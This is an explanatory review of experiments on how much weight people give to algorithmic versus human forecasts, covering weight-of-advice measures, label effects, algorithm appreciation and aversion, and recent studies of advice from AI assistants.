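# Do people defer more to algorithmic forecasts than to human ones, and when?

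## What deference to a forecast is and how experiments measure it

Deferring to a forecast means letting it replace one's own judgment, wholly or in part. People can defer to a human forecast, such as a surgeon's estimate of a patient's odds, or to an algorithmic one, such as a weather app's. An algorithmic forecast is produced by a formula, a statistical model or an AI system. Since the 1950s psychologists have suspected that people resist algorithmic forecasts and prefer human ones, and many experiments have tested this.

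Experiments have not given a single answer to whether people defer more to algorithms than to humans. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes often bet on a less accurate human instead. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people adjusted their estimates further towards a number when the experimenters attributed it to an algorithm than when they attributed it to other people. Both findings can be true because the experiments differed in what participants knew about the forecaster, often in what they compared it with, and in how they gave their answers. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from such differences in design.

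### Where the question came from

The suspicion was a by-product of research on accuracy. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which of 3,000 Illinois parolees would succeed on parole. He counted how many of 21 facts about each case (the crime, the sentence, the person's age and so on) were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count when they predicted success and much worse when they predicted failure, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996) know of no earlier comparison of the two ways of forecasting behaviour, according to their paper *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

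Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected such comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction an expert weighs up the information about a case mentally, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better, according to the extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a tie. In 1954 Meehl was cautious about generalizing the result, because nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and they gave little information about how skilled the experts were.

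Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed how crude the formula can be in his work on linear models, which multiply each predictor by a weight and add up the results. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) looked at psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers had rated them some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. A model with three predictors (test score, undergraduate grades and selectivity of the student's college) reached 0.38 with statistically fitted weights and 0.48 with equal weights. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the size of the gap between the committee and the models is uncertain.

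Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. For example, in a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival once a regression combined them.

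In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies that predicted health or human behaviour. Dietvorst and colleagues summarise it as finding that algorithms were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had already reported that 64 of the studies favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly equal and 8 favoured the expert, counting a win only when the margin was comparable to 60% correct predictions against 50%. In most of the studies the experts had the formula's data and more, so if anything the comparison favoured them. It is fair to say that formulas were rarely worse than experts in these domains and often better. The studies tested formulas and older statistical methods, so the accuracy of a present-day AI system on other kinds of question needs to be tested separately.

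One of the studies in Meehl's book touched on deference. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students. When they knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they moved away from it and tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. Professionals also disbelieved Meehl's conclusion, and Logg and colleagues point out that for decades the evidence for distrust of algorithms consisted largely of anecdotes about such reactions.

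### Three measures

The simplest way to measure deference is to have people choose a forecaster and pay them according to its accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants play a university admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done relative to their classmates. Before ten paid predictions, each participant chose whether their own estimates or a statistical model's would determine their bonus for all ten, at one dollar for every estimate within five percentiles of the truth. The payment gives participants a reason to choose the forecaster they expect to be more accurate, but someone who barely prefers the model makes the same choice as someone who is sure of it. When the alternative is their own estimate, participants may choose it because they distrust the model or because they are attached to their own view.

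A finer measure comes from the judge-advisor experiment. The participant (the "judge") gives an estimate, sees advice, and estimates again. The weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 40, sees advice of 70 and settles on 52. They have moved 12 of the 30 points toward the advice, so the weight they put on it is 12/30 = 0.4. The weight would be 0 if they ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it fully.

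The ratio can't be computed when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, even though hearing their own number repeated may well have made the person more confident. If the advice is only slightly different, tiny revisions produce huge weights. A final estimate can also land outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. In the example, 76 would give a weight of 1.2 and 34 would give −0.2. Logg and colleagues reset such values to 1 and 0, a common practice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an older estimate that they make up perhaps less than 5% of cases. Still, resetting negative values to 0 treats a person who moved away from the advice like one who ignored it, which raises averages a little. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes estimating the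 weights by regression instead of computing a ratio for each trial.

An average weight also hides how individuals respond to advice. A mean of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way toward the advice, or that four people in ten copy it and the rest ignore it. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four earlier experiments in which people chose one estimate outright, their own or the advisor's, in close to half of the cases, averaged the two in about 20%, and used some other mixture in the rest.

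Many researchers began applying this design to AI advice around 2020. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that those studies typically used systems that output a single label, so they measured deference by whether people accepted or rejected it. This measure is poorly suited to conversations with a chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) argues that an open-ended exchange gives people more evidence of the system's competence, but also exposes them to more rhetoric and appeals to authority.

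Finally, questionnaires ask people how much they trust a forecaster, how confident they are in its estimates, or which source they would prefer. The answers measure attitudes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust and reliance do not always go together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, notes that a person may trust a system highly because it happens to agree with them, or may have to rely on a system they do not trust. It concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system when they should.

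### How much deference would be right

None of these measures says whether a given amount of deference is sensible. For that one needs a benchmark, and in a simple case there is an exact one. Suppose that the person's forecast and the advice are both unbiased (neither runs high or low on average) and that their errors are independent. Each has an error variance, the average of its squared errors. Bednarik and Schultze derive the weights that make the combined estimate as accurate as possible. The best weight on the advice is

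person's error variance / (person's error variance + advisor's error variance)

Two equally accurate forecasters should therefore meet in the middle, at 0.5. If the person's errors have a spread (standard deviation, the square root of the variance) of 20 and the algorithm's a spread of 10, the variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight on the algorithm is 400/500 = 0.8. For that pair, different weights lead to these errors:

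| Weight on the algorithm | Error spread of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.35 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

Someone whose errors are typically twice as large as the algorithm's can still improve on its forecast slightly by giving their own a small weight, because independent errors partly cancel. Copying the algorithm is nearly as accurate, and more accurate than averaging the two forecasts equally.

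Both assumptions matter, especially independence. A person and a model that work from the same data tend to err in the same direction. If their errors in the example correlated at 0.5, the best weight on the algorithm would rise from 0.8 to 1, and the person's own estimate would add nothing. In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, participants saw the same information about each student that the model used.

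People also have to estimate how accurate each forecaster is, and Bednarik and Schultze calculate what happens when they get this wrong. If the person in the example misjudges the ratio of the two error variances by a factor of three in their own favor, they give the algorithm a weight of 0.57 and end up with an error spread of 10.3, slightly worse than if they had copied the algorithm's forecast. When the forecasters differ little in accuracy and people judge the difference poorly, simple averaging is safer than trying to fine-tune the weights.

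### What people do instead

People usually move well under halfway from their own estimate towards the advice they receive. Logg and colleagues put the usual movement at 30 to 35% of the way, mostly in response to advice from other people. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 39%, with signs that including unpublished studies would lower the figure. The average was 32% when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Once the analysis accounted for this impression of quality, the actual accuracy of the advice had no separate effect.

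This habit is called advice discounting, the tendency to give one's own judgment too much weight relative to anyone else's. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but cannot see the reasons behind the advisor's. Another is egocentrism, which has some support. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining other people's.

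Underweighting a peer's forecast reduces accuracy only slightly. If two forecasters' errors both have a spread of 20, one who gives the other's forecast a weight of 0.35 ends up with a spread of 14.8, against 14.1 at the ideal weight of 0.5. Giving the better algorithm in the table the same weight of 0.35 leaves a spread of 13.5, when the ideal weight would give 8.9. Underweighting therefore does the most damage when the advice is much better than the person's own forecast, as many algorithmic forecasts would be if Meehl and Dawes were right.

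Giving an algorithm's forecast little weight does not prove a dislike of algorithms. Algorithm aversion, as most experiments can test it, means giving an algorithm's forecast less weight than a comparable human forecast, or choosing a worse human forecaster over the algorithm. Algorithm appreciation means giving a forecast more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Experimenters test for appreciation by varying the source label, which states who or what produced the forecast. Aversion and appreciation both compare two sources, whereas overreliance means giving a forecast more weight than its accuracy deserves, and underreliance means giving it less.

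People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little, as they did in one experiment by Logg and colleagues. The 671 participants estimated a quantity from a picture. Some then saw advice from one randomly chosen earlier participant, and others saw advice from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314. On average, they gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. This difference, a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33), shows appreciation of the algorithm. But the best weight on one peer's advice is 0.5, and the best weight on an average of 314 people's estimates is practically 1 if their errors are independent. By that standard, participants underrelied on the person by 0.26 and on the algorithm by 0.66. People could also prefer human advice and still follow a bad algorithm too far.

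Research on AI advice often defines errors in reliance case by case. Raees and Papangelis describe overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. On this view, someone who always follows an accurate system has not relied on it appropriately, because they never told good advice from bad. That seems too strict for forecasting. Someone who can't spot the system's mistakes may do best by always following it. A probability forecast is also seldom simply correct or incorrect, since an event with a 20% chance will sometimes happen.

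The Brier score is the usual measure of error for probability forecasts, and lower scores are better. Logg and colleagues use the version that runs from 0 to 2. It adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, which is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.8, and so gave 0.2 to its not happening, scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens. A forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Another common version counts only the event itself and runs from 0 to 1. Its scores on yes-or-no questions are half as large, so scores from different papers may need converting before they are compared.

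A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Logg and colleagues gave some participants a forecast, from an online tournament, of a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016. Sanctions were imposed on December 29, and the forecast scored 1.55. The forecast may have been poor or unlucky. Only a run of forecasts can show which, because it reveals calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 12% will see the event happen about one time in eight, score 1.55 each time it does, and average about 0.21 over all such questions.

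## The same forecast labelled as human or as algorithmic

A person may follow a weather app more closely than a neighbour because they have noticed that the app is right more often. To isolate the effect of the source, experimenters show two groups of participants the same forecast, telling one group that an algorithm produced it and the other that people did. If the groups move their own estimates towards the forecast by different amounts, the difference comes from the label and whatever participants infer from it.

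It is hard to find a number that both labels describe truthfully. Logg and colleagues used averages of many people's estimates, which come from people but also from a very simple algorithm, since averaging is a calculation. Other experimenters have invented the advice or misstated its source.

### When the human source is a stranger or a crowd

In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again, with a chance of a $10 prize for an accurate final answer. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an older experiment, and it was one pound off. Some participants read that it was the average estimate from a past experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from the estimates in a past study. The algorithm group gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, and the other group gave it 0.30.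 At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise their guess by 9 pounds if the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and by 6 pounds if it was labelled as people's.

That gap is modest beside the differences among individuals (d = 0.42). If the weights followed a bell curve, a random member of the algorithm group would have moved further than a random member of the other group about six times in ten. The label also affected confidence. Participants' rating of the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the truth rose by about 9 points out of 100 after advice labelled as algorithmic and by 4 to 5 points after advice labelled as human. Older participants followed the algorithm as much as younger ones did.

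Logg and colleagues then moved to questions that seem less suited to calculation. In one experiment participants saw a graph of each of ten songs' past positions in the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, and forecast the song's rank that week. In another they played matchmaker. They read a description of a man or a woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted on scales from 1 to 100 how attractive and how funny the first person would find the second, and how much they would enjoy dinner together. In both cases the advice was the average of earlier participants' answers. The label made about as much difference as it had with the photograph:

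| Participants estimated | Number of participants | Stated human source | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on human source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song ranks | 215 | 275 earlier participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 earlier participants | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Body weight | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
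| Age | 671 | One of 314 earlier participants | 0.34 | 0.24 |

A statistically minded participant would give a crowd's average much more weight than one stranger's guess. In these experiments, participants gave the human advice a weight of 0.21 to 0.30 when the label described a crowd and 0.24 to 0.35 when it described one person. The tasks and samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but the label "275 other participants" does not seem to have increased the weight people gave the advice. Part of the apparent appreciation of algorithms may therefore be a failure to give averages of people's judgments enough weight.

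The study in the last row of the table departs from the pure design, because its descriptions told participants that the algorithm drew on all 314 people, which was a good reason to prefer it. Yet the gap between the two weights, 0.10, is the smallest in the table.

Logg and colleagues asked 226 people, some of them business students, to define an algorithm. The largest group, 42%, described mathematics or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Most of them apparently associated the label with calculation, which may be why people gave more weight to a numerical answer when it was labelled as algorithmic.

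These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the materials of the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, many of them reached through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered a chance to win $100 for accurate predictions of the weights. The researchers expected participants to distrust algorithms, as Meehl's colleagues had in the 1950s, and predicted that they would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Participants instead gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight. Senior researchers were no more accurate than graduate students.

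Giving each group only one source might hide a preference that appears when people see both options, so Logg and colleagues let 52 further participants in the second body-weight experiment choose between advice from another participant and advice from an algorithm. Of these, 39 (75%) chose the algorithm. The preference weakened but remained when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. National security professionals discounted advice whether it was labelled human or algorithmic.

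### When the human source is an expert

*The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) had reported the opposite result with stock prices. Two groups received identical advice, a predicted price and a range in which the price should fall, but one group believed it came from a human expert and the other believed it came from a statistical method. Participants adjusted their own forecasts further towards the advice when they thought an expert had given it.

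One obvious difference between the two sets of experiments is who the human forecaster was. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, it was an anonymous participant or a group of them, with no claimed expertise. In the stock price experiment, it was a specialist. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, listed how a set of earlier studies had described their human and algorithmic sources. The human was usually a physician, a financial expert, or "a very well qualified person" in studies where participants favoured the human, and another participant or a group of them in studies where they favoured the algorithm.

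Such a list can't settle the matter, because the studies with doctors were also about medicine, where people may dislike algorithms for other reasons. But one entry is suggestive. Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies of attitudes to machines that make moral decisions, and most found aversion. But in the ninth, participants read that a doctor had a success rate of 75% and a computer system 95%, and they favoured the computer.

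Hou and Jung then tested the explanation directly. Workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, Mechanical Turk, answered questions such as how many of 100 people would find one of two paintings more creative, or what percentage of a mixed colour was purple. After seeing a suggestion, they answered again. The suggestion was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9. This kept the distance to the advice about the same for everyone, so participants couldn't judge a source by how far its suggestion was from their own answer. But the suggestions contained no information about the right answer, so the experiments can't show whether following them would have helped.

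In the first experiment, the human was another worker who had scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment, and the algorithm was an "Artificial Intelligence System" with the same record. Participants gave the AI system's suggestions an average weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. For the second experiment, Hou and Jung changed only the names, pictures and descriptions, presenting the human source as a group of experts with years of experience and the algorithm as one that combined several workers' earlier responses. Participants then gave the human suggestions an average weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45, a shift from algorithm appreciation to aversion of about the same size.

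Since both descriptions had changed at once, it was unclear which had done the work. The third experiment compared six labels, with each participant seeing one human and one algorithmic source:

| Source | Description | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | A group with years of experience | 0.69 |
| AI | An AI system that had scored higher than most participants | 0.61 |
| Computer | A computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
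| Algorithm | An algorithm that combined several workers' responses | 0.51 |
| Person | A person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
| Fellow worker | A worker who had scored higher than most participants | 0.41 |

Results varied much more among the three human labels than among the three algorithmic ones, and the average for all humans (0.52) did not differ reliably from the average for all algorithms (0.56). An experimenter would have reported algorithm appreciation after comparing only the AI with the fellow worker, but aversion after comparing only the algorithm with the experts. After Hou and Jung corrected for multiple comparisons, the only reliable differences were between the experts and the two ordinary people, so the ranking of the algorithmic labels could be due to chance.

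The samples are a weak point because Hou and Jung excluded most participants, keeping 47 of 120 in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They set the exclusion rules in advance and expected such losses from a pilot. But one rule removed anyone who moved well past the suggestion or well away from it, and the suggestions were so close to the first answers that straying by five points was enough. This left people who made small, orderly adjustments. In the first two experiments every participant saw both kinds of source, so the exclusions probably did not create the reversal, but the exact weights may not hold for a wider population.

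### Beliefs about accuracy or a taste for humans

If the human's standing and the algorithm's stated ability account for most of the label effect, people may be responding to how accurate they expect each source to be. The formula for the best weight on advice can be turned around to show what accuracy a given weight implies, if the person is weighting sensibly and the errors are independent:

advisor's error variance / person's error variance = (1 − weight) / weight

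The weight of 0.69 on the experts fits a belief that their typical error is about two thirds of one's own. The 0.41 on a fellow worker fits a belief that the worker's is about 1.2 times one's own. In the first body-weight experiment by Logg and colleagues, the implied error was 1.1 times the participant's own for the algorithm and 1.5 times for the average of earlier participants. Hardly anyone does this arithmetic, and the general habit of discounting advice lowers all of the weights. Still, a label can change behaviour by changing beliefs about accuracy, without any liking or disliking of machines. Those beliefs can be badly wrong, since the average of 415 guesses was off by one pound.

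Hou and Jung measured such beliefs by asking participants to rate each source's "expert power", meaning the influence it has through knowledge or competence. On a scale from 3 to 21, the AI system scored 15.4 and the fellow worker 12.4 in the first experiment, while the experts scored 16.6 and the algorithm 13.2 in the second. When the analysis controlled for these ratings, the label had no separate effect on the weights. However, participants gave the ratings after accepting or ignoring three suggestions. People who have just followed a source have a reason to call it competent, so deference may partly explain the ratings.

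The stock price experiment is harder to interpret. According to Hou and Jung's list, its participants read about either a financial expert or a statistical model, each of which "makes good stock price predictions". The expert had more influence, even though the two descriptions claimed the same quality. Participants may have preferred a human regardless of quality. Hou and Jung suggest another explanation, that the same words mean different things when applied to a person and to a machine, and that the word "expert" itself implies extra competence. Their first experiment supports this, because participants rated the AI system as more competent than the fellow worker although the two were described as having identical records. But the explanation is very hard to refute if any remaining preference can be attributed to extra competence implied by the wording.

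A better test would separate the belief that algorithms are less able from a dislike of choosing them. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) presents a model that distinguishes the two. In a preregistered experiment, participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers, which counts against a general dislike of algorithms, at least when people judge finished answers. People might still be reluctant to follow an algorithm when deciding how far to move their own forecast.

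### When the label says AI

The algorithms in the experiments so far were averages, statistical models or invented systems. Since 2022, a participant who reads "AI" is likely to think of a chatbot they have used, so the label effects found in older experiments may no longer hold.

The closest recent evidence suggests that the label makes little difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and three colleagues, which deceived participants about the source of advice so that equivalent advice appeared under a human or an AI label. Participants' beliefs after the advice, plotted against their beliefs before it, looked much the same under both labels. The paper calls this evidence suggestive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) goes further, describing growing evidence that people's use of advice does not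 depend on whether the adviser is artificial or human. That seems too sweeping given the reversals that Hou and Jung produced, though it would be a fair description of an average over many experiments, some with labels that make the human sound better and some with labels that make the machine sound better.

Some signs of caution towards AI remain. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants judged medical advice from an AI or from a human. They took longer over the AI's advice in both experiments, but agreed with it less often only on difficult cases in the second. The paper explains the delay with a model in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold for deciding, and it finds a higher threshold for AI advice. People asked to avoid mistakes show a similar pattern. A participant can therefore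 be warier of an AI and still follow its advice as often, which a measure of weight on advice would miss.

In an experiment described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations with a licensed nurse, an AI trained on medical data or ChatGPT. They trusted the nurse more, but how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than who gave it. Because the nurse was licensed, the result does not show how people would respond to an ordinary person's advice. The experiment also measured trust, which can differ from whether people follow the advice.

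The finding about intuitive advice points to a limit of experiments with bare numbers. Participants can judge a bare number only by its label and its distance from their own estimate, whereas AI systems usually give reasons in a recognisable style. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) separated the effect of the style from the effect of the label. For each of eight personal finance questions, the experimenters prepared one recommendation in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts and figures the same. They then showed each version with the matching label, a wrong label or no label. The large label effects in experiments with bare numbers may come partly from participants having so little else to go on.

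Using identical advice can also require atypical human advisers. In the setting of *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people's judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's recommendations, so an experimenter who wanted to match the two would have to pick human advisers who happened to agree with the AI. Participants might then form odd beliefs about where the advice came from. Showing the same forecast under both labels isolates the effect of the label, but outside the laboratory people rarely get the same forecast from a human and an AI.

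### Company AI, personal AI and a human expert

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, report a September 2026 forecasting experiment with figures for two kinds of AI and a human expert. The paper considers an organisation that gives an employee a recommendation through its own system, knowing that the employee may also ask a personal assistant such as ChatGPT. If the organisation can predict the assistant's answer, its best response is to shift its own recommendation in the opposite direction. For example, if the right figure is 500 and the assistant's answer will be 550, a recommendation of 450 leads an employee who averages the two to 500. The best size for the shift depends on how likely the employee is to consult the assistant and how much weight they give to each source.

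Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, act as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice they saw was fixed in advance and labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw both AI recommendations, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's, 0.28 to the personal AI's and 0.35 to their own first estimate. Shifting the city AI's recommendation as described reduced the average final error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5. In other rounds participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and in 20% with the longest code and shortest time limit,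 and 20 of the 69 never succeeded.

Six rounds showed only one source each, and these are the ones that bear on the label. Liu and Sinchaisri summarised them in two ways:

| Stated source | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

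The company AI ranks first on the pooled weights, while the human expert ranks first on the averages. The rankings differ because of how the pooled weight is calculated. It is the single number that best predicts all the revisions, which makes it an average of the weights from individual rounds, with each round counted in proportion to the squared distance between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose a participant puts a weight of 0.8 on advice that is 100 away and 0.2 on advice that is 10 away. The simple average is 0.5, but the pooled weight is (0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 100) / 10,100, or 0.79. A few rounds with very distant advice can therefore determine the ranking. The sources can't be told apart on either measure. The three intervals overlap almost entirely, and the largest difference between the averages, 0.056 between the company AI and the expert, could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

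A larger sample would not have fixed this, because the experiment did not show the same forecast under different labels. Everyone saw the company AI in the first two rounds, the personal AI in the next two and the human expert in the two after that, and each round had a different task. Any difference between the sources could just as well be due to the tasks, which ranged from grant applications to public health, or to the order of the rounds. Participants also learned the true outcome after each round, so they had already seen how well the AI forecasts had done before the human expert appeared.

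## What happens after people see the algorithm make mistakes

In most of the label experiments, participants had little more than a description of the forecaster to judge by. People who use a weather app or a satnav for a while also see it make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues, whose 2015 paper gave algorithm aversion its name, proposed that seeing these mistakes is an important reason people turn against algorithms. They suspected that most drivers shrug off choosing a slow route themselves but lose confidence in a satnav that makes the same mistake.

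### Betting on a model after watching it

Participants chose whether to bet on their own predictions of business students' success or on a statistical model's. Before choosing, they were randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students, each followed by the student's true percentile. Another made 15 predictions of their own and saw the true percentile after each. A third did both, and a fourth went straight to the choice. All of them read that thoughtful analysts had built the model from data on hundreds of past students.

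*An example data analysis* reworks the raw data of the first experiment, which had 361 participants, and gives the number in each group who bet on the model. The table sets these choices beside participants' guesses about how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth, the margin that earned a bonus:

| Practice stage | Bet on the model | Guess for the model | Guess for themselves |
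|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 47% | 37% |
| Saw only their own results | 63% | 48% | 27% |
| Saw only the model's results | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Saw both | 23% | 37% | 32% |
| True rate | | 18% | 14% |

Seeing the model's results cut the share of participants who bet on it from about two thirds to a quarter. Seeing their own results, which were worse than the model's, did not make participants more willing to bet on the model over their own estimates. Those who saw both sets of results bet on the model least, even though they had the best information and still guessed that the model would be right slightly more often than they would.

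Dietvorst and colleagues ran four more experiments:

| Participants | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | Students' percentile | Own estimates | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 206 | Students' percentile | Own estimates | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 410 | States' rank for airline passengers | Own estimate | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 1,036 | States' rank for airline passengers | Own estimate | 4.3 | 8.3 |
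| 354 | Students' percentile | Another participant's estimates | 22.0 | 26.6 |

In the airline task, participants ranked American states from 1 to 50 by the number of passengers who flew out of them in 2011, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. They made ten practice forecasts, then bet on a single paid one. People made 15 to 29% more error than the model in the student task and 90 to 97% more in the airline task. Across the five experiments, 741 participants saw both the human and model results in practice, and 610 of them (82%) saw the model do better.

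In four of the five experiments, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The second experiment had no comparison group because all 206 participants saw both records. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had not seen the model's results bet on it, against 23% of those who had seen both records, a gap of 41 percentage points. The published test statistics imply a gap of at most 24 points in the last experiment, and of at most 13 and 16 points in the two airline experiments. The reaction was therefore weakest where the model was about twice as accurate as the participants. In the smaller airline experiment, the drop among people who had seen the model outperform human forecasts could be chance (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger one partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

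In the last experiment, participants chose between betting on the model and betting on someone who had taken part in the first experiment. Those who had seen the model err still bet on it less often, so attachment to one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. Such attachment may contribute, since people bet on the model more often against a stranger than against themselves, but that comparison is between two separate experiments.

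Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, those with no practice stage rated the model 3.0 on average, and those who had seen only the model's results rated it 2.5. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments. Seeing the human perform reliably lowered confidence in the human only in the last experiment, where the human was someone other than the participant. Confidence doesn't fully explain the choices, because most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

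### How much of the reaction was a mistake

Logg and colleagues point out that in the control conditions of these experiments, where participants had not seen either forecaster perform, people chose the algorithm more often than the human. People who are new to a statistical model and know only that competent people built it tend to favour it. Researchers have nevertheless often cited these experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues mention a 2017 article that cites them for the claim that people trust humans more than computers.

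Much of the confidence people lost in the model had been unwarranted. Participants with no practice guessed that it would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while those who had watched it forecast guessed 28%. The true figure was 18%. The task was very hard. If the students were spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who answered "50" every time would have been off by about 25 on average, compared with 22 for the model and nearly 27 for the participants. People who were shocked by the model's errors were right to learn that the task was hard, but many did not conclude that the same difficulty would affect their own forecasts.

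However, participants sometimes judged the model and themselves by the same standard. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 16.7. The true figures were 6.0 and 2.2. People who saw only the model's results halved their expectation of it, to 15.2, and people who saw only their own halved their expectation of themselves, to 8.4. On this measure people learned equally fast from both kinds of error, and their expectation of the model fell by more states because it had started higher.

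Betting on oneself also cost little. In the first experiment, the average loss was 40 cents over ten forecasts, and results varied so much between people (a standard deviation of $1.52) that many lost nothing. About a third of participants who saw both records in that experiment had matched or beaten the model during practice. Participants also gave all their ratings and guesses after placing the bet, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

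### Whether people forgive machines less

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, call this "asymmetrical forgiveness" and list it as one of several mechanisms behind algorithm aversion. But in the betting experiments, the people and the model did not make the same mistakes, and the people's errors were larger.

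Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) did hold them constant in two scenario experiments with 1,199 participants (*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*). In one, a state commission tested a college's admissions by giving either a human officer or a computer program the applications of 100 former students, 30 of whom had failed to graduate. The officer or program had to pick out those 30 and missed 16. Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how much it should worry the commission, and recommended officers or algorithms for the next five years. The other experiment was about checking the sound quality of loudspeakers.

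Tariq and colleagues also varied which method participants were told was normal. Half read that the college had used a human officer for ten years, that about 85% of colleges did the same, and that colleges depended on their officers. The other half read the same about algorithms. When using a human was the norm, participants judged the algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a human. When using an algorithm was the norm, the difference shrank or disappeared, and participants' recommendations for the future went against the human who had erred.

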